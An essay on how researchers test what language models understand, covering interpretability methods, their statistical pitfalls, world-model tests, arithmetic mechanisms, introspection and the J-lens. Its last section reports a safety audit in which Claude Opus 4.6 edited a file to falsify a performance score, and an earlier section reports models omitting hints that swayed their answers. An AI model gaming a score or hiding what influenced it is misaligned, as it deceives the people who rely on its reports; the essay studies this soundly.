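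Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and Haiku wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. Similar changes worked for most of a further set of poems. Haiku also adjusted the earlier words so that the line led up to its new ending. This is good causal evidence that Haiku had chosen a word in advance and was writing towards it.

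The result is less complete than the explanation of clock addition because it identifies an important step but not everything that finds the candidate words or fits a line to them. It is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A reader who sees only the published examples could easily overestimate how well anyone understands the model.

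### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity was significantly related to the task. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons. Someone who tests 1,000 places and accepts a 5% risk of error at each one should expect about 50 false discoveries.

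*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem. It calls a result a dead salmon if a full analysis still produces an explanation when researchers run it on a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism. The paper distinguishes four ways explanations fail.

Estimation error, the problem in the dead salmon brain-scan study, occurs when researchers have too little data, make too many comparisons, or get a result that would change with another sample or random starting point. More data and the usual statistical corrections can fix this.

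Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If researchers had allowed only Clock explanations for Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, the best fit would have been about 75%. Large error terms in Haiku's attribution graphs are a warning of the same problem.

A correct result can fail to support a claim because it measures something else. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, but the features scored about as well on standard automatic measures of interpretability as those from trained networks. This makes sense because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives. Saying that a feature responds to the word "bridge" can be correct, but it doesn't show that the network has learned a concept of bridges.

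The fourth failure is non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes it as the deepest problem, because collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

### Testing an explanation against random networks

A randomised-network test can reveal many mismatches between measurement and claim. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to *B* copies with random weights, and count how many copies score at least as well as the trained network. Then they calculate

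*p* = (1 + number of such copies)/(*B* + 1)

Suppose a probe reads from a trained model whether a film review is positive, and gets 80% of 1,000 reviews right. Guessing would get 50%, which is about 19 standard errors lower, so chance can't explain the result. The researchers then train the same kind of probe on 20 copies of the model with random weights. If the best of these probes gets 77%, *p* = 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If three of them get 80% or more, *p* = 4/21, or 0.19, and the first probe's success is no longer good evidence that training taught the model anything about sentiment.

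*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports such a test on BERT, with 100 random copies. Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they didn't do significantly better there than on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained model only in the middle layers.

In the third experiment, probes on a small language model, Pythia-160M, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens before the first layer. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. Probes on the trained layers did clearly better, but much of the location information they found was already in the embeddings before the model processed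 the name.

A layer that does no better than a random network on such a test may still contain the information, because some of what the words carry survives random processing. The test measures only what training added. If the random network keeps the trained embeddings, the test helps measure what training added beyond them, rather than everything it added.

Outperforming a random network isn't enough to establish a mechanism. The Clock and Pizza algorithms would both do so easily, and researchers would still have to find out which one their model used.

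### When several explanations fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied non-identifiability in networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

An even smaller network, made up for illustration, shows how two explanations can compete. It has two neurons, and its output is the first minus twice the second:

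| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On one reading, the first neuron detects "at least one", the second detects "both", and the output combines them into "at least one but not both". On another, a value of 1 in the first neuron already means "exactly one", and the output copies it. Both readings fit all four rows.

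We can decide between the two readings with an intervention. If we copy the first neuron's value of 2 from the last row into the second row, the output becomes 2. The "at least one but not both" reading predicts 1, because one input is on and the second neuron doesn't indicate that both are. The other reading predicts 0, which is further from the actual output.

Interventions didn't always identify a single mechanism in Méloux and colleagues' networks. Several circuits reproduced the full network's behavior perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Different algorithms also passed every test in which the researchers swapped internal values between runs and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. A single algorithm could fit equally well in different places in the network.

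This kind of swapping test belongs to a method called causal abstraction. Researchers propose an algorithm, find a translation between its variables and the network's activations, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough translation can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, which involved completing sentences about Mary and John, their translations passed 100% of the swapping tests on language models with random weights. Those models couldn't do the task, so the match came from the translation, just as a flexible probe can learn random labels.

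### Backup pathways

Redundant parts in a network can mislead researchers who test what a part does by removing it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1, copies it to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains 1. If researchers remove A, the output doesn't change, because B still contains the input. They might conclude that A does nothing. If they remove B instead, they might conclude the same about B.

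The network uses both A and B, but either alone reproduces its answers perfectly. A search for the smallest faithful circuit would therefore return only one of them, which is not the right explanation of the network.

Real models have such backups. In the GPT-2 circuit, Wang, Variengien and colleagues removed the heads that copy "Mary" into the answer and found that the model's preference for "Mary" barely fell, because other heads took over the copying. Researchers have since found similar compensation elsewhere and named it the hydra effect.

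### What researchers can do about it

Researchers could respond by restricting which explanations count, either by accepting only simple ones or by allowing only simple translations between activations and variables, which would block the trick that matches any algorithm to a random network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop criteria of this kind, based on what makes an explanation good elsewhere in science. But simplicity gives no reason to prefer A or B, because the two circuits are mirror images. A restriction can also exclude the correct explanation, as accepting only Clock explanations would have done for the Pizza network.

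Another reply is to use richer interventions. If researchers set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 similarly refutes the view that only A matters, so only the circuit with both parts fits the results. The completeness standard would also have exposed the mistake, because removing A from the circuit "A alone" leaves nothing, whereas the full network still works without A.

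We know in advance how this tiny network works. In a large model, however, a backup may become active only for some inputs, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions would reveal it. Each additional intervention can rule out explanations, but researchers can rarely be sure that they have tried enough.

A third group of researchers question whether there must be a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that scientists often use several explanations of the same thing for different purposes, and that each could be judged by what it lets people predict and change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely takes this view, but argues that usefulness must also be tested against random networks and reported with its uncertainty. If A and B fit equally well, researchers should report both. Someone who believes that every network implements one true algorithm can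 also accept this advice, since they would still need evidence to identify that algorithm.

How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation. Someone who wants Haiku to end a line with "green" only needs to know that adding a certain feature at the line break usually works, even if the model has other ways of producing a rhyme. A developer who removes a circuit to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions needs to know much more, because one working backup would restore the behaviour.

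## When tests, internals and the model's own account disagree

Researchers can test a model, examine its activations and ask it how it reached an answer, and the results sometimes conflict. A model may give good directions around a city without having a consistent map of it, or explain a calculation in a way that doesn't match its internal computation. Many of these conflicts shrink once we identify exactly which claim each piece of evidence supports.

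### Good directions from an incoherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the Manhattan experiment that Vafa later described to the Harvard Gazette. The researchers used a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions from one to the other. The training data did not include the map itself.

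Some models learned from shortest routes, some from "noisy" shortest routes that allowed for changing traffic, and some from random walks through the city. All of them seemed to learn the streets well. Almost every turn they predicted was possible, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. Linear probes also identified the current intersection from the activations at least 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained model.

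Predicting a possible next turn is a weak test of whether a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which each of the seven columns can hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves over 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full.

Their stricter test used two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. Any directions that work after one route also work after the other, so a model with a coherent map should treat the two alike. A second test used two different places. Some directions are possible from only one of the two, and the test measured how many of these the model could distinguish.

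| Training routes | Possible next turns | Treats two routes to one place alike | Tells different places apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The figures in the third column look worse than they are, since a model fails on a pair of routes if it treats even one of 30 sampled continuations differently after the two routes. But the weakness also made the shortest-route model bad at recovering from detours, which a driver with a map could do. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with the possible turn that the model ranked lowest, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%.

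Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from each model's directions, adding a false street only when a route made no sense without it. Even the random-walk model's map contained many impossible streets. They built it from randomly chosen trips, on which about 20% of that model's routes were invalid, not from the trips on which it was right 99% of the time, but maps based on more typical trips looked similar. As a control, they took correct routes and added random mistakes at the same rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors in using an accurate map can't explain the model's results.

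### Does wider training produce a better map?

The random-walk model probably did better because it had seen more of the ways streets connect, including what can follow a wrong turn, which shortest routes never show. Two Othello models show a similar difference. For the model that Li and colleagues trained on random legal games, different openings that led to the same board had the same continuations 98% of the time, compared with 0% for the one trained on championship games. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the model trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, while the championship model completed only 5%.

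Strong players avoid bad moves, so championship games include few of the boards that follow from them. But there were also far fewer championship games, about 140,000 compared with 20 million random ones, which could explain some of the difference. Comparing the taxi models partly tests this explanation. The noisy-route model had 14 times as much training text as the shortest-route model and many more weights, yet it was no better at recognising that two routes led to the same place. More text and a larger model were therefore not enough. But the random-walk model, though the same size as the noisy-route model, had nearly three times as much text, so an experiment that changed only the variety of routes would be better evidence.

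*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) suggests that model design and the test also matter. In its experiments on the same taxi data, adding layers helped substantially, while widening them hardly helped. The paper also excluded trips that required planning further ahead than the training routes did, because a model with a good map could still fail to plan a long trip.

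Large language models can show the same kind of inconsistency. GPT-4 solved all of Vafa and colleagues' puzzles about how three people were seated. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which statements could be added matched in only 21% of cases. Most of its individual answers could still have been right, because a case counted as a match only if the answers agreed on all five statements tested. A model that answered correctly 90% of the time on each statement, with independent errors, would pass only 37% of the time.

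### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler accurately described the orbits of planets, and Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that had learned to predict orbits had also learned anything like Newton's law.

They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

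*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The model predicted the forces poorly, though it should have needed only a few examples to learn them if it had been using something like this law to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions, and the program found a different one for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law all five times.

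The model may have had no way of learning the planets' masses. In the simulation, a planet is too light to move its sun noticeably, and planets don't affect each other, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The best formula was then *m*₁/*e*^*r*, which is still wrong. The results are good evidence that this model didn't use Newton's law. It may have learned regularities more like Kepler's, which are enough to predict an orbit.

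They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times, with the force at ten of them, and asked them to predict the other forces. Most of the predictions were poor. These models certainly had Newton's law in their training data, but the prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so they had to recognise what the numbers were. Someone who suspected gravity could have multiplied each force by the squared distance and seen that the result hardly changed. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old. The test shows that the models often failed to recognise where the law applied, but not that they didn't know it.

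### Othello again

The same study seems to contradict the experiments in which researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal board. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained models to predict the labels from a few examples. A model that organised games by board should predict the same label for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without pretraining scored 0.71. The pretrained model also tended to give the same label to different boards if they allowed the same moves.

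The editing experiments were about finding legal moves, while the new result concerns whether such a model uses the board when it learns a new task, so both can be true. But Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that these models don't use the board on new tasks is a little too strong. When they trained the models to predict which colour had more discs, the transformer with Othello training got 95.6% right and the one without it got 75.4%, so something the first had learned about the board must have carried over.

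### Correct sums from many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found evidence that four models, including Llama-3-8B, do arithmetic with what they call a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely. This differs from both memorising the answers and learning a general method.

One neuron in Llama-3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction, such as 226 − 68, lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, the two together would favour 158, 168 and 178. A third that did the same for numbers between 140 and 160 would leave 158 as the best answer, even though none of the three had calculated it.

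Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. When they replaced the activations of everything else with averages, the remaining circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each type of calculation. They matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the result lies in this range".

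To test whether the rules mattered, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and by less on other sums. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. When they switched off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a particular sum, accuracy fell much further. In one model, switching off 25 neurons per layer brought it close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

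They also looked at why the models made mistakes. More neurons applied to the sums the models got wrong than to the ones they got right, but in total those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. The mistakes therefore didn't happen because no rule covered those sums.

This is strong causal evidence that the neurons matter, but weaker evidence that there is no general method, because the researchers chose which rules to look for. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, add with a version of the Clock algorithm. According to the paper, the models place each number on a helix, which combines a line showing the number's size with circles that repeat at intervals such as ten. A helical description needs only nine values, and at some layers it fitted the activations better than a standard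 statistical summary with 27.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. A circle that repeats every ten numbers encodes the last digit, which a neuron that supports answers ending in 8 could use. Nikankin and colleagues similarly regard the wave-like patterns described in earlier work as only part of the mechanism. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how models do arithmetic as an open problem.

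Both accounts mostly concern short sums written in digits. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites 2025 work on a group of attention connections that carry the numbers to where the model computes the answer. These connections were enough for plain sums but not for word problems or code. Nikankin and colleagues studied only models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, and they warn that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

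### How Claude says it adds

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates roughly how large the sum is, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but it doesn't match the paths in the graph. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing them in a single step.

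Haiku's wrong explanation of how it added shows that a plausible explanation can come from a different process than the one that produced the answer. It doesn't count against Haiku's ability to add, since people also use grammar correctly without being able to state the rules. It also doesn't show that Haiku was lying, because that would require Haiku to have known how it really got the answer.

Haiku's mistakes might not have exposed the difference. If its estimate were ten too low, it would answer 85, the same answer someone gets by forgetting to carry the 1. An answer of 105 would be harder to explain as a carrying mistake, but a tester would have to wait for Haiku to give it. Here the internal evidence can distinguish the two methods when a handful of test results can't.

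### Hints that models don't mention

Haiku gave its explanation after it had answered. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, so the written steps might be more reliable. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to A when it saw the hint, the hint had probably caused the change. The researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

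Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the test needs no access to activations, so anyone can repeat it on a newer model.

The test covers only cases in which a hint changed the answer, and a model can leave out an influence while the rest of what it writes is correct and useful, so we can't conclude that 75% of Claude's reasoning was false. For some problems, a model has to write down intermediate results because it can't otherwise keep track of them. We can test whether the model relies on one of those results by changing it and seeing whether the final answer changes. But a model can use a hint without mentioning it, so the absence of an influence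 from its written reasoning is weak evidence that the influence was absent.

### Can a model notice a change in its own activations?

To check whether a model can report its own internal states, researchers need to know what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) created them himself by steering the model towards a concept, such as text in capital letters, while it was answering a question. He told the model that he might be injecting a thought and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

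An injected concept can make a model talk about shouting, and the model could then infer from its own words that something had changed. Lindsey therefore looked for cases where the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models he tested, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the injection strength and layer that worked best.

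That success rate is low, but the publicly released models rarely reported an injection when there hadn't been one. A model that said "yes" at random 20% of the time would raise about 20 false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the successes aren't just guesses.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word into models' replies and asked whether they had meant to say it. They usually said it was an accident. When he also injected the word's concept into their activations from before the reply, they more often claimed to have intended it, and sometimes made up a reason. Their answers therefore depended partly on earlier internal states, which introspection requires. But the injection also made them wrong about what they had intended.

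Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection test on large models with published weights. These models could often tell that something unusual had happened without being able to identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as "apple", and came earlier than correct ones. The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the concept correctly. If a model often guesses "apple", a correct guess of "apple" is weak evidence that it identified the concept.

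Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate rates of detecting artificial changes in a model's activations, with no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection worked best when the model was acting as the assistant it had been trained to be, which suggests that the ability comes largely from the later stages of training. Lindsey is a co-author, so Lederman and Mahowald's replication is the more independent check. Together, the results support the claim that some models can sometimes detect such changes, but they don't show that a model can describe how it normally adds two numbers.

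### Which evidence should come first?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't establish whether a model has beliefs, desires or intentions by matching its internal states to a list of features of those attitudes. They give the example of a lawyer who accepts, for the purposes of a trial, that her client is innocent but doesn't believe it. A probe that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false would probably respond to both belief and acceptance. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the situation and the stakes and see whether the model still treats the statement as true.

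Friedman and Duede also point to an earlier probe for truth, trained on affirmative sentences, that failed on negated ones. Researchers have since found more general patterns, but a property other than truth, such as being widely believed, could produce similar results. Friedman and Duede want researchers to combine internal methods with demanding tests of behaviour in many settings.

The taxi models support this view. A probe could find the current intersection more than 90% of the time, but only the tests with alternative routes and detours revealed how poorly the models used that information. The later Othello results suggest that internal edits have a similar limit. The edits showed how a model used its board in one task, but not whether it would rely on it in another.

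Beckmann and Queloz give more weight to internal organisation. They discuss "Blockhead", an imaginary machine proposed by Ned Block that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. If the table covered every conversation anyone could test, Blockhead's behaviour would never reveal that it was using a table. Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings from inside language models make it increasingly hard to see them as mere imitators, provided that there is a theory of which internal structures matter for understanding. They would ask which mechanism a model uses for a particular task.

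Arithmetic is a good case for looking inside a model. A model that adds correctly could be recalling memorised answers, applying a bag of heuristics, using the Clock algorithm or carrying the one. More tests could rule out some of these, but looking inside is a much more direct way to find out which one it uses. Friedman and Duede could rightly reply that someone who only wants to know whether the model will add correctly should test it on more sums.

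A more cautious rule would accept a claim only when different kinds of evidence agree. This would prevent some mistakes, but agreement between weak tests is weak evidence. The shortest-route taxi model passed both the next-turn test and the probe, so a rule that required only those two to agree would have wrongly concluded that it had a good map. The rule can also be too strict. If the model's own account had to agree as well, we would have to deny that Haiku can add.

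Which kind of evidence should count most depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model can handle detours, a test with detours should outweigh a successful probe. If the claim is that a model carries the one when it adds, evidence about its circuit should outweigh both its correct answers and its explanation. For a claim about introspection, researchers need both the model's report and an independent way to check it. Lindsey could check the reports in his experiment because he knew what he had injected.

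| What researchers find | Example | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, edits and a detailed mechanism agree | Network that adds on a 113-hour clock | This network uses this mechanism for this task |
| Good predictions and a good probe, but failure after small changes | Taxi model trained on shortest routes | The model does well on familiar routes and encodes its location, but has no reliable map |
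| Edits work on one task, but the model makes limited use of the same structure on others | Othello models | The model uses the board to find legal moves |
| Correct answers that depend on many narrow rules | Llama-3-8B | The model can do sums of the kind tested, at least partly by combining such rules |
| Correct answer, but the explanation doesn't match the circuit | Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 | The model can do the sum, but its explanation is not evidence of how |
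| A hint changes the answer, but the reasoning doesn't mention it | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The hint influenced the answer, and the written reasoning is incomplete |
| The model sometimes reports an injected concept and rarely raises false alarms | Claude Opus 4.1 | The model can sometimes detect this kind of change in its activations |

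## How much has been measured in current models

Many of the activation experiments described so far used small or old models, such as Othello-GPT and Mistral-7B. Van Duijn and colleagues show how typical this is by grading how much research exists on several abilities at each level of evidence. The table gives their grades for four abilities. The last column covers agents, which are models that take actions, such as running code, and respond to the results.

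| Ability | Behavioural | Representational | Causal | Behavioural, for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic understanding | Extensive | Growing | Sparse | None |
| World models | Growing | Growing | Growing | Sparse |
| Theory of mind | Extensive | Sparse | Sparse | Sparse |
| Self-knowledge | Growing | Sparse | Sparse | Sparse |

Van Duijn and colleagues list no representational or causal evidence on any of these abilities in agents. In the experiment they consider decisive for theory of mind, researchers would edit an agent's representation of another player's beliefs during a game and see whether the agent played differently. The game could be Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. As far as van Duijn and colleagues know, nobody has run this experiment.

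They also conclude that behavioural evidence dominates for every ability. Their grades support this for three of the abilities, but world models get the same grade at all three levels. Even for world models, the only causal evidence they cite is two studies that edited Othello-GPT's internal board. For theory of mind, they cite Zhu and colleagues' steering of models with 7 billion weights. Causal experiments require access to the weights, so researchers have mostly done them on small models and narrow tasks.

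### What the grades leave out

The grades in the table describe how much research has been done, not how strongly it supports understanding. For example, the "extensive" behavioural evidence that van Duijn and colleagues cite on linguistic understanding includes Wu and colleagues' tests with changed rules, in which GPT-4 did much worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10.

One grade can also cover conflicting results. For self-knowledge, van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, which suggests that it could use information an outside observer lacks. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical.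 A model's answers matched its own sentence probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

Van Duijn and colleagues don't say how many studies a literature needs to be graded "growing" rather than "sparse", so another reviewer might grade the same literature differently. They name only a few examples for each grade. The table omits Prakash and colleagues' work on how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks beliefs, although that model is ten times larger than the ones Zhu and colleagues studied.

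Experiments by Turpin and colleagues have been cited as causal evidence on self-knowledge. In their prompts, the first option was the right answer to every example question. Models then tended to choose the first option, but gave other reasons for their choices. The experiments changed the prompt and not the model's internal state, so this is behavioural evidence, even though it reveals a cause.

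The grades also depend on how van Duijn and colleagues categorize each study. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested multi-step reasoning and reports about internal states in several Claude models. The table lists this work only under consciousness, though the Anthropic researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

### Reading words from Claude's activations

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran most of the experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They wanted to identify concepts that a model could put into words if asked, even if it was not about to mention them.

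A model multiplies its final activations by a fixed table of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token. Researchers can apply the same table to an earlier layer, but the layers encode information differently, so the results from early layers are often unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues therefore first estimated how a small change in an earlier layer affects the final one:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final/∂*h*

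Here *h* stands for the activations at one layer and token, and *h*_final for the final activations at the same token or a later one. The fraction records how much each final activation changes for a tiny change in each earlier activation. Averaging over 1,000 prompts keeps the effects that an activation has in general and removes those that depend on one particular text. The scores are then

scores = *W* · norm(*Jh*)

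where norm rescales the result. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that these activations tend to make the model say, either immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in the text the model wrote.

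The J-lens gives each token its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as whatever can be built from a few of these directions at a time, usually no more than 25. J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

To test whether the model uses these words, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured the activations along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6.

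They repeated this with 50 questions that required one unspoken step, each time replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The new answer became the model's top answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals, the unspoken step, took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the numbers directly, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its legs. If the direction for "spider" just contained a bit of "8", both swaps should work at the same layers.

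The J-lens might detect only the kind of representation it was designed to detect, so Gurnee and colleagues also represented each unspoken concept without it, by averaging the activations from several prompts that implied the concept. They then split this average into the part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10–15% of its variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the rest. When they held the J-space values for the concept fixed, swapping the rest worked in only 6% of cases.

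This is good causal evidence that large commercial models use unspoken intermediate steps. Part of the J-space's advantage is built in, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this for experiments on models' reports, but it is less obvious that the same directions should also represent the steps of a calculation.

Another experiment tested whether different tasks use the same representation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the right ones for China. Across all 192 trials, which also covered animals, months and number words, the swap worked in 76, or 40%. Doubling its strength raised this to 101, or 53%.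 Countries worked best and number words worst. The results support the claim that tasks share representations for some concepts, but the France example makes the effect look more general than it was.

### What the models could do without it

In some tasks, a word could be read from the model's activations but the model did not use it. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language's name in its activations, for example replacing "Spanish" with "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, so someone who only read the activations could not have told the two tasks apart.

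They then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. When this ablation covered the most layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. Performance on summarising and translating fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, but scores on the exam-style benchmark MMLU hardly changed. A model can therefore keep a high MMLU score after losing nearly all its ability to do this kind of silent reasoning, which is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of reasoning.

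The model's performance on school mathematics problems held up much better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think writing the steps down reduced how much the model had to hold internally.

The researchers conclude that the J-space is necessary for flexible tasks but not for automatic ones, such as continuing a text. This is informative only if they classify the tasks independently of whether the model needs the J-space to do them. They mention that one could define "automatic" as whatever the model can do without the J-space, but then no experiment could contradict the conclusion.

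### What Gurnee and colleagues do not claim

The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared space that all of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has several of the same functions, such as supporting reports and reasoning. They do not claim that Claude has the brain's architecture, in which signals travel back and forth between separate processors. In Claude, information passes through the layers once for each token.

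They also consider the J-lens incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single token, and it may miss similar representations in the early layers.

The study's mechanistic explanation of the spider example is also incomplete, because it identifies an important intermediate state but neither the circuit from webs to "spider" nor the one from "spider" to 8. The strongest claim it supports here is that recent Claude models often answer two-step factual questions by first representing the missing step and then using it.

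Some of the readouts are harder to interpret. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something while copying a sentence, the J-lens showed words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. Before the model's later stages of training, the figures were 17% and 30%. Anthropic writes in its summary that Claude seems to notice when its control fails, but the study calls this interpretation speculative because the instruction alone might have produced the words.

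### Internal evidence in safety audits

Developers test their models before release and usually publish the results in a document called a system card. Most of these results come from observing the models' behaviour, but Anthropic describes a case from its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which researchers also used the J-lens. They had asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score instead. The J-lens showed "realistic" while the model was deciding to make the edit and "manipulation" while it typed the false values. Anthropic takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model wanted the values to look plausible.

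The edited file alone shows that the model falsified the score. The J-lens readings add weaker evidence about why it did so. "Manipulation" could describe an intention to deceive or the act the model was carrying out. To tell which, auditors could compare these readings with readings from cases where a model changes the same numbers for a legitimate reason.

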